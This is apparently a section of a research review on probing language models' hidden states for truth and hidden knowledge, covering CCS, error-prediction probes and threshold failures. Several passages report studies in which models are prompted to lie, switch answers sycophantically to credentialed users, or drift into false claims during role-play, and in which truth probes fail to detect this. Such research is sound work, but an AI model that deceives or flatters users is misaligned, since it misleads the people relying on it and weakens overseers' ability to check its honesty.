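### Other features that satisfy the same conditions

CCS relies on few things in a model besides truth satisfying the rules of consistency and confidence. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) proves that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy them.

Let *h* be 1 if a question has some property unrelated to its answer, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0, so no probe can have a lower loss. A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to sort the questions in any other way. This is done by replacing *p* with 1 − *p* wherever the probe disagrees with the new sorting. The loss stays the same provided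 that it treats true and false symmetrically, which required a small correction to the original formula.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find one or that a linear probe could compute its output from real hidden states. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In the first, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS no longer did better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, it sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word.

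In the second experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review and said that Alice thought it was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the real sentiment of the review poorly, as did two simpler methods that also work without labels. A probe trained on labelled reviews still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations still encoded it, but the methods without labels had picked out a more prominent feature.

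Farquhar and colleagues point out that this feature may not represent Alice's belief. The probe might only detect whether the last word of the text matches the "positive" or "negative" in the sentence about Alice. The prompt also states that everyone copies her, which makes the result more likely. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

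The third experiment's results are harder to explain by word matching. The prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of texts correctly, except for companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, and the rest mostly gave the right one. The two simpler methods usually gave the right topic.

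In all of Farquhar and colleagues' comparisons, CCS agreed with one of those simpler methods more often than chance would explain. That method finds the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" states differ most and ignores logical consistency. An earlier analysis of the original results, which they cite, found it 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. CCS's effectiveness seems to come mostly from the pairs of statements, with the logical conditions adding little.

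Burns anticipated that a model might contain several truth-like features, including one for what people would say, but expected only a few, so researchers could list them all and look for differences. For example, on a question too hard for any person, the feature for human opinion should give no clear answer, while the feature for the model's own view might give a clear one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. The disagreement is unresolved because nobody has counted the features, but the Alice experiments show that low loss alone can't identify the right one.

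### Whether a model's states contain private information about its errors

Another kind of probe reads the hidden state at the end of a question, before the model has answered, and predicts whether the answer will be right. Some researchers have concluded from high scores on this task that models represent whether they know an answer. But some questions are hard for almost any model, and a probe could score well just by recognising hard questions.

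Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a classifier could predict from the question alone whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. They trained the classifier on the output of a separate text-encoding model, which has only 22.7 million parameters and no access to Llama-3-8B. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

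Several cues make this possible. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the subject of a question helps predict whether the model will answer it correctly. A question that offers two choices is easier to get right by luck. Some datasets also list only one of several correct answers, so correct answers to certain types of question can be marked wrong.

The clearest case is ParaRel, a set of factual questions. A probe on Llama-3-8B's hidden states reached an AUC of 0.89, and the classifier given only the question reached 0.83. When Seo and colleagues tested both on subjects that hadn't appeared in training, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58. The hidden states therefore contributed something, and contributed more on the new subjects, but a classifier with no information about the model could achieve most of the probe's original score.

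That comparison may still favor the larger model, because Llama-3-8B could understand the question better than the tiny encoder does and so be better at judging its difficulty. A comparison with another model of the same size would be fairer. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Masked by Consensus*, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. To predict whether each model would be right, they trained probes on that model's hidden states and separate probes on the other models' hidden states.

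On the full test sets, a model's own states did not reliably predict its success better than other models' states did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal about one model's success would also predict another's, which could hide any private information a model holds about its errors. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions in this group, the model's own states predicted its success better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling a particular fact. In mathematics there was no advantage even on the questions where the models differed, and on one of the two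 datasets the other models' states usually did better.

The factual advantage is often given as about 5%, but this is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe covers:

share = (own AUC − best outside AUC) / (1 − best outside AUC)

In a version of the experiment that added Qwen-3-32B, the absolute gain in AUC, averaged over layers, was between 0.015 and 0.034 in 11 of 12 factual combinations. For Gemma on the TriviaQA dataset, the gain was 0.034 and the share 6.8%, which implies that its own probe scored about 0.53 and the best outside probe about 0.50, both close to guessing.

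Using only questions on which the models differ also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If Llama's states contain a signal that Llama will succeed, that signal is misleading on every question in the subset, so some of the gap may reflect private information in the outside model rather than in the one under test. Either way, at least some of the models have a little private information about their factual errors.

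These probes are weaker evidence that a prompt could help than their scores suggest. A signal that an answer is likely to be wrong doesn't contain the right answer. A prompt that made a model use the signal could help it decide when to abstain, but the model would need other information to correct the mistake.

### What happens when the instructions change

The direction that a probe identifies with truth in a model's hidden states can change when the prompt asks the model to judge a statement, so a probe trained under one prompt may not work under another. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?", using four tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. For simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were almost at right angles. Probes trained under differently worded questions had similar directions,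 so the main change came from asking for a judgement at all.

Putting a question before the text also made the signal more general. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to statements about cities when the model saw only the text, but its average AUC on the cities was 0.96 when a question came first. Even with the question, probes transferred badly to harder tasks, such as checking how many of five cities are in Germany.

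The angle between two truth probes, even a right angle, is a poor guide to whether they detect related notions of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared probes for many kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. The ordinary measure of the angle between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A measure that gives more weight to directions along which the hidden states vary more explained 98%. Two probes can differ along thousands of directions in which the hidden states barely vary and still classify statements alike.

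When Farquhar and colleagues reused the "Professor Smith" prompt from *TruthfulQA*, which asks for care, true and false answers became somewhat easier to separate without labels in Chinchilla's hidden states. Other models showed no such clear pattern. Farquhar and colleagues treat this sensitivity to wording as a flaw in the methods, since a detector of knowledge shouldn't depend on it. But it may also be a small sign that asking for accuracy can make the distinction between true and false more prominent inside a model.

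Instructions to deceive have a larger effect. Long and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to act as a dishonest assistant and assess each statement incorrectly. Its accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10%. Some models were less affected, and Mistral-7B still got 92% right. A probe trained on hidden states from this condition predicted the instructed answer well. Since the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, the hidden states must still have contained information that separates true statements from false ones. The probe can't show whether the model still represented the fact itself or only the word it was about to output.

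Long and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the model it was honest and must always be truthful. The hidden states stayed close to those under a neutral prompt, and accuracy on the simple statements stayed at 97%. The deceptive prompt moved the hidden states much further, most sharply around layers 10 to 15 of 32 in Llama. Perhaps the honest prompt had little effect because the model was already set to answer truthfully. The statements were also too easy for the experiment to reveal much improvement.

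A harder test is to train a probe under ordinary conditions and then apply it, without retraining, to the model under different instructions. Ying and colleagues trained probes on statements that were true by definition, empirically, logically, ethically or within a work of fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the AUC was only about 0.55 (chance is 0.5) when the true and false statements followed the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world".

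That figure is easy to misread because in this test Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies, since they broke the instruction. A probe that tracked truth would therefore have scored near 0, and one that tracked obedience to the instruction near 1. The probes' scores were near neither value. A probe trained on all the datasets scored well on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But to succeed on this test, it had to rank false statements above true ones whenever the prompt asked for dishonesty. So the direction seems to track whether an answer is the expected kind more than whether it is true.

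The same probes also failed on sycophancy, again with an AUC of about 0.55. The model had answered a science or mathematics question, then switched its answer after a user with impressive credentials favoured another option. Ying and colleagues call the new answers lies, but some might be changes of mind, which a truth probe shouldn't flag, since it isn't unreasonable to defer to someone with a doctorate in the subject. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected the switched answers better in base models than in tuned ones. Their AUC was 0.74 for both the 70-billion and 8-billion base versions of Llama, but after tuning it was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Tuning may leave the direction for simple facts unchanged, as Du and colleagues found, and still separate it from whatever happens when a model defers to a user.

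In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to basic questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the probe ranked the incorrect answers as more factual. So they trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, to find a direction that stayed the same under this instruction.

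The new probe failed in a different way. The researchers gave the model a prewritten conversation in which it gradually began to talk about the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. On unrelated questions, the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones, and the model got 95% of them right. On questions about chakras, the probe's ranking reversed, and the model's accuracy fell from 78% to 0%. CCS was even less reliable, often doing worse than chance on unrelated questions after a long conversation.

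Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. When a script had two copies of the model argue about whether they were conscious, the ranking reversed each time the speaker changed. Stories clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so experiments on small models may understate how much context changes a probe's output.

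What the model represents as true may really change with the role, in which case it could honestly tell a user that chakras have magical powers. Or the probe may have been detecting something else all along, such as which answer suits the current speaker. That answer matches the truth only while the speaker is a careful assistant. The experiments don't separate these possibilities. In both cases, a probe that works on short factual questions can't certify an answer given late in a strange conversation.

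Text in the prompt could also push the representation back towards the facts. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user asked the model to review its responses and report any problems, and the model criticised what it had said. The probe's ranking of answers about chakras moved a long way towards the correct one, but not far enough to put the right answers ahead. Because the added text included both the request and the criticism, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the request.

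## Facts that models rank correctly but do not state

A prompt can correct a model's mistake only if the model has information that favours the right answer over wrong answers to the same question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this information three open models hold and how much appears in their outputs.

### Knowledge as a ranking

Their definition starts with a question, a set of plausible answers, and a score for each answer that comes from the model. Pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that score, is

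K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

If the question can be worded in several ways, K is the average over all the wordings. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 when every pair is ranked correctly and 0 otherwise.

Take the capital of Australia again, with one right answer, four wrong ones and invented scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model outputs it | Score from a probe |
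|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | yes | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Sydney | no | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Brisbane | no | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Perth | no | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Canberra is paired with each of four wrong answers. Its output probability is higher than those of three wrong answers but lower than Sydney's, so K is 0.75 and K* is 0. The probe scores Canberra above all four, so both measures are 1 when computed from the probe's scores. This model would usually answer "Sydney", although its hidden states contain enough information to rank Canberra first.

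Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to output tokens, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

K resembles the AUC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so a probe can't raise it just by recognising hard questions.

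### Comparing a probe with a prompt

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores. The simplest is the probability that the model produces answer *a* to question *q*, which multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

This tends to penalise long answers, so another version takes the *n*th root. The remaining score, P(True), comes from a separate prompt that shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is "A: CORRECT" or "B: INCORRECT". The score is the probability of A when A and B are the only options. P(True) matters most for the argument about prompts because it allows a direct comparison between asking the model for a judgement and using a probe.

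The internal score came from a linear probe that read the hidden state after the question and answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They used only questions that the model got right with greedy decoding, because if the model lacks a fact, the probe can't learn from that question how hidden states distinguish right answers.

The tests used about 1,700 questions for each of three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). Each question asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. Such questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. The candidate answers to each question were the model's greedy answer and 1,000 random samples, plus the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers,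 with over 99% accuracy according to a human check.

The probe gave a higher K than all three external scores for every model and relation. The gaps below are relative to the best external score:

| Model | Average gap in K |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% |
| Average of these three | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B (smaller test, with 200 samples per question) | 12.5% |

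A 40% gap means that K is 1.4 times as high, as it would be if it rose from 0.5 to 0.7, not that 40% of what a model has stored is hidden. Llama's gap is almost as small as Qwen3-32B's with a quarter of the parameters, so Qwen3-32B's small gap is weak evidence that the problem shrinks with size.

P(True) was the best external score in every test. In Llama it was well ahead of the other two external scores, which is why that model's gap is so small. Asking a model to judge an answer can therefore bring out information that is missed when the model is only asked to give one.

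An example from Gemma shows both the value and the limits of this. Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
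| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The judging prompt raised the score of "Volvo Buses" from near zero, but scored "BMW Group" just as highly. The probe ranked both correct answers above the other four. However, it scored all six below 0.5, so someone using that threshold to approve or reject single answers would have rejected them all.

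### Right answers that the models never produced

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list and scored it like the rest. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The share fell to 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

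They then measured how many errors someone could fix by sampling 1,000 answers and choosing one:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sampled answer | 22.0% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.3% |

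Choosing answers with the probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. Adding the missing answers would have gained another 8.3 points, or about 40% of the greedy score. That gain is out of reach in practice, because adding the right answer to the list requires already knowing it. On about a fifth of the questions, the samples included a right answer but the probe picked a wrong one. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses.

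The gap in K poorly predicts how many errors can be fixed by letting the probe choose the answer. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only 4%, while Llama had the smallest and gained 15%. K depends on the whole ranking, including different phrasings of the right answer, but the probe's choice depends only on which answer it ranks first. Gekhman and colleagues left P(True) out of this comparison, so it doesn't show whether a judging prompt could have chosen as well as the probe.

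The 9% result might reflect a shortcut, in which the probe learned to favour answers written the way the database writes names. Every correct answer in the probe's training set exactly matched the database's name for the person or company, and the answers added later were also database names. But classifiers trained only on the text of the same examples reached about 50% accuracy on new questions, no better than chance, while a probe on the hidden states reached 64%. A crude shortcut is therefore unlikely, though the text classifiers could have missed a subtle one.

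### Whether labels explain the probe's advantage

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled pairs of answers, while the judging prompt contained no worked examples. The labels probably didn't teach the probe the facts, since Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test. But they could have taught it which patterns in the hidden states best separate right answers from wrong ones for these four relations.

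Hidden knowledge also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the experiment tested only three external scores. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording of each question and didn't optimise the prompt that asked for answers, although the few versions they tried made little difference. A better judging prompt would add another external score and could narrow the gap between internal and external scores. The results are therefore strong evidence that the hidden states held more than these prompts brought out, but weaker evidence that this is true of prompts in general.

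Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had made the same kind of comparison in two older base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They trained probes on labelled answers and compared the probes with the models' output probabilities on general yes/no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK).

| Accuracy | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, output | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
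| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question-answer pairs. The tuned model's answers were 6.9% more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, while the probe was still 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ. So on two of the three datasets, training examples helped the output at least as much as they helped the probe. However, fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may have done more than help the model express what it already represented. The experiment doesn't show that a prompt could have had the same effect.

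Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, also found that labels matter. Prompting alone didn't produce well-calibrated estimates of whether an answer was right, but fine-tuning on about a thousand graded answers beat the other methods they tried. When estimates are well calibrated, answers rated 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time.

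Liu and colleagues traced much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. When GPT2-XL or GPT-J gave a confident wrong answer, the probe often favored the right one only slightly. That counts as a correct answer, but it is weak evidence that the model holds the fact. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, where the outputs did little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues had used a single prompt for each dataset and suspected that a better one existed, especially for CREAK, where the gap was largest.

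On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the two scores was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, raising GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%. Adding the output should not have helped if the probe had simply measured what the model represents as true while the output distorted it.

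This explanation applies only partly to Gekhman and colleagues' results. K depends on the order of the scores, so being equally overconfident about all answers doesn't lower K and can't produce a gap. But K gives full credit for a correctly ordered pair however close the scores are. In the Volvo example, the probe's 0.080 for "Volvo" against 0.065 for "BMW Group" counts as much as 0.465 against 0.002. Some of the 40% may therefore come from slight preferences.

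In later work on a yes/no logic task, Villuri and colleagues also found that much of a similar gap was already present in the output scores.

### Models that keep repeating a wrong answer

The right answer is easier to recover if the model occasionally produces it. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the tuned Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once.

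Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect errors from the hidden states at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They then used the probes to choose among the model's 30 answers to each question. This raised the tuned Mistral's accuracy on trivia, common-sense and mathematics questions. On trivia, the gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question, including those the model mostly got wrong and those on which it was split between two answers.

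Part of that gain comes from how Orgad and colleagues grouped the questions. If a model nearly always gets a group of questions wrong, accuracy on that group can rise a lot but can barely fall. Even a useless probe that ignored how often each answer appeared would pick "Blaenavon" half the time. But it would also replace many correct answers with wrong ones on questions where the model was mostly right. Their probe brought a minimal gain on those questions and improved accuracy overall, so it must have contained information about which answer was correct.

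That information may not be very general. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely beat a score based only on output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe's advantage therefore seems to depend on labelled examples from a similar kind of task. Probes on freely written answers may also succeed by relying on visible features of the text. In one of Villuri and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that used ten of these features, including length and format, did about as well as the probes.

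*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, reporting that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. When a false answer comes from a strong association with the subject, the model's internal processing can look nearly the same as when it recalls a fact, so probes would struggle to detect the error. This is compatible with Orgad and colleagues' results, because their probe only had to help on some questions, but it suggests that the errors a model makes most fluently may also be the hardest to detect from its hidden states.

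### What a prompt can do when the right answer is rarely sampled

If a model has a 0.3% chance of producing the right answer in each sample, the chance that the answer never appears in 1,000 samples is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples therefore probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in each one. Drawing more samples won't help much. Asking the model to check its samples won't help either, because even if it rejects all the wrong answers, the right one isn't among them.

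To work, an instruction to be accurate would have to change the probabilities themselves by a large factor. In the Volvo example, "BMW" was about 63 times as likely as "Volvo". Even a remarkably effective instruction that made "Volvo" ten times as likely relative to "BMW" would leave "BMW" about six times as likely as "Volvo".

But all 1,000 samples came from the same prompt, and a different prompt can have a large effect. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and found facts that a model stated correctly under one prompt format but got wrong under another, although the question stayed the same. They searched specifically for such cases, so their results show that formatting can determine whether a model answers correctly, but not how often this happens.

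Similar evidence comes from much stronger models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. With this context, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could supply 95% to 98% of the facts. Without the context or a chance to reason first, frontier models could not reliably recall 26% to 34% of them.

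The gap between stored and known facts looks larger because the two were judged by different standards. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if the model answered all four ordinary questions. Two of those were reverse questions, which asked for the fact's subject instead of its object. For stored facts, GPT-5's recall was 82.9% on the direct questions and 74% on the reverse ones. Rewording a question made no significant difference. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be knowledge that the right context can bring out. The context that worked best in their tests was the passage from which the model had probably learned the fact, and a person asking the question is unlikely to have that passage.

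Models can generate some useful context themselves. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of questions, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The measure was the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 samples. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in one case. Most of the questions asked for a single fact, so they required little deduction.

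Two further experiments on Gemini-2.5-Flash help explain the effect. In one, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of hard factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so extra computation helped even without useful content. In the other, they extracted the related facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest into a prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning in the share of questions that the model answered correctly in at least one sample. A prompt can therefore bring out answers that the model would almost never give to the bare question. However, when the model recalled false facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

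Reasoning may reach the same facts that Gekhman and colleagues found in the hidden states of smaller models, but this is only an inference, because neither study checked whether a probe would have ranked the recovered answers first. Reasoning helped the more capable models less, apparently because they already recalled more without it.

Related facts helped most in these experiments, and the words "answer correctly" contain none. The words might still help indirectly if they led a model to recall more before answering. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It compared four reasoning models with and without the instruction to "think step-by-step", and found that by default they don't reason as well as they can when recalling facts.

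## Where a correct internal verdict is lost before the answer

Villuri and colleagues used yes/no questions to follow a model's verdict from the hidden states to the final word and measure how much of it was lost at each step. With only two possible answers, it is easier to see where a model goes wrong than with a question such as "Which company produces the Volvo B58?", which has countless possible answers. In their smallest model, most of the loss came from a single threshold, at which the answer switches from NO to YES.

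### How a margin becomes an answer

A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. To get the logit for YES, it multiplies each number in the final hidden state *h* by the matching number in the list for YES and adds up the results. If w(YES) and w(NO) are the two lists, the logit margin is

m = w(YES)·h − w(NO)·h = u·h, where u = w(YES) − w(NO)

If the model has to choose between YES and NO, greedy decoding gives YES when the margin *m* is above 0 and NO when it is below, so the size of the margin is lost.

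Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 6, and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and 3. Both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the margin's AUC is 1.0. But all four margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and is right half the time. With a threshold of 4 instead of 0, it would make no errors.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three failures that can make a model's answers useless, each with different implications for prompting:

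- A misplaced threshold. The margin ranks the items well, but nearly all the margins are on the same side of 0, as in the example. Anything that shifts them all by about the right amount will correct most of the answers, and a change to the prompt could do this.
- A readout that misses the information. Suppose the hidden states are (3, 1) and (2, 1) for the valid items and (3, −1) and (2, −1) for the invalid ones. A probe can separate them perfectly using the second number. If *u* picks up only the first number, the margins are 3 and 2 for both kinds of item, and no threshold can separate them.
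- Absent information. Neither the margin nor a probe does better than chance. A prompt can change how often the model says YES, but it can't make the answers more accurate unless it also gets the model to work out something new.

Comparing the margin's AUC with a probe's helps tell these failures apart, though a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the information is absent. Villuri and colleagues also argue that only access to a model's internals can repair the second failure. That seems too strong, because a new prompt produces new hidden states, and the verdict may end up where *u* can pick it up.

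### A model that always answered YES

In the main experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions about logical conclusions. The questions came from 30 patterns of proof, each written out on 20 topics. The model saw the premises of each of these 600 proofs twice, once with a valid conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning. Most changes reversed a statement, for example by adding "not", while others swapped two names or phrases.

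The model also always answered YES when the two options appeared in the opposite order. Negating the question reversed every right answer, but the model still answered YES almost every time and most of its few NO answers were wrong, so accuracy fell to 38%.

The linear probe reached an AUC of 0.964 when trained on 29 patterns of proof and tested on the remaining one. The model's own margin, which requires no probe or training, had an AUC of 0.887. Every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. The model's output scores therefore already contained most of the information the probe found.

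Villuri and colleagues then fitted a new threshold on 29 patterns and tested it on the remaining one. The new threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin, so that half the answers were YES, worked equally well. This method needed no labelled answers, but it did require knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

A simple calculation suggests how much of the error each failure caused. If the scores for valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, the best accuracy any threshold can reach is

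best accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.887 gives about 80%, and 0.964 gives about 90%. The measured accuracies were 81.0% for the margin and 89.8% for the probe. So the misplaced threshold cost the model about 31 percentage points, and the imperfect readout cost it about 9.

The probe relied partly on cues other than logic. With the premises removed, a probe could still separate valid from false conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, perhaps because adding "not" often makes a sentence less plausible. But on false conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, the probe's AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the hidden states did reflect a comparison with the premises.

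Larger models had much less to repair:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when replying freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could reply freely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO and were counted as errors. Of the other replies, 93.7% were right. The model had the correct verdict internally and a well-placed threshold, but it didn't always follow the instruction to answer in one word.

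A little information was still missing from the larger models' answers. The 4B model got 82 trials wrong, and the probe was right on 63% of them. But the probe was wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right, so replacing the model's answers with the probe's would have raised accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

These results come from artificial English-language tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters. By 4 billion parameters, the gap between the probe and the margin had nearly closed on this task, which suggests it would be small in stronger models too, though it could be larger on tasks those models find hard.

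### What worked examples and other wording change

Villuri and colleagues predicted that if the threshold was the main problem, worked examples would help by moving the margins, even if they taught the model nothing about logic. They then tested this by putting four worked examples in Qwen3-0.6B's prompt.

| Same 1,120 trials | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in standard deviations from 0 | +4.64 | +0.01 |
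| Share of margins above 0 | 100% | 52.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The four examples moved the average margin almost exactly to 0 but barely improved the AUC, so overall they achieved about as much as one fitted number. They did change the ranking somewhat, and the rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.79.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on four classification tasks. When every example in the prompt carried the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less. When the labels were nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words, so they seem to treat the labels in the examples as a list of permitted answers. Adding examples to a prompt can therefore make a model's threshold worse as well as better.

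Examples can also change the ranking. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, studied seven models of 2 to 70 billion parameters on tasks such as judging film reviews. They measured how well a classifier could separate the hidden states for different answers, and how closely the direction of separation matched the difference between the output vectors for the labels (*u*, in the notation above). Eight examples barely improved the separation but greatly improved the match. The examples therefore repaired the readout, since the measures of direction ignore any shift shared by all items.

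The two results probably differ because the models started with different problems. Villuri and colleagues' prompt told the model to answer YES or NO, and *u* already ranked the conclusions well. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, a prompt might just end in "Sentiment:", leaving the examples to show which words to use.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found another case in which examples changed the ranking. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether short German texts came from a person or an AI. Sixteen labelled examples reliably improved the ranking in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages, while two examples hardly helped. The results correspond to a rise in AUC from about 0.44 to 0.63 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B, and from about 0.31 to 0.42 for the tuned version, which still ranked the messages backwards.

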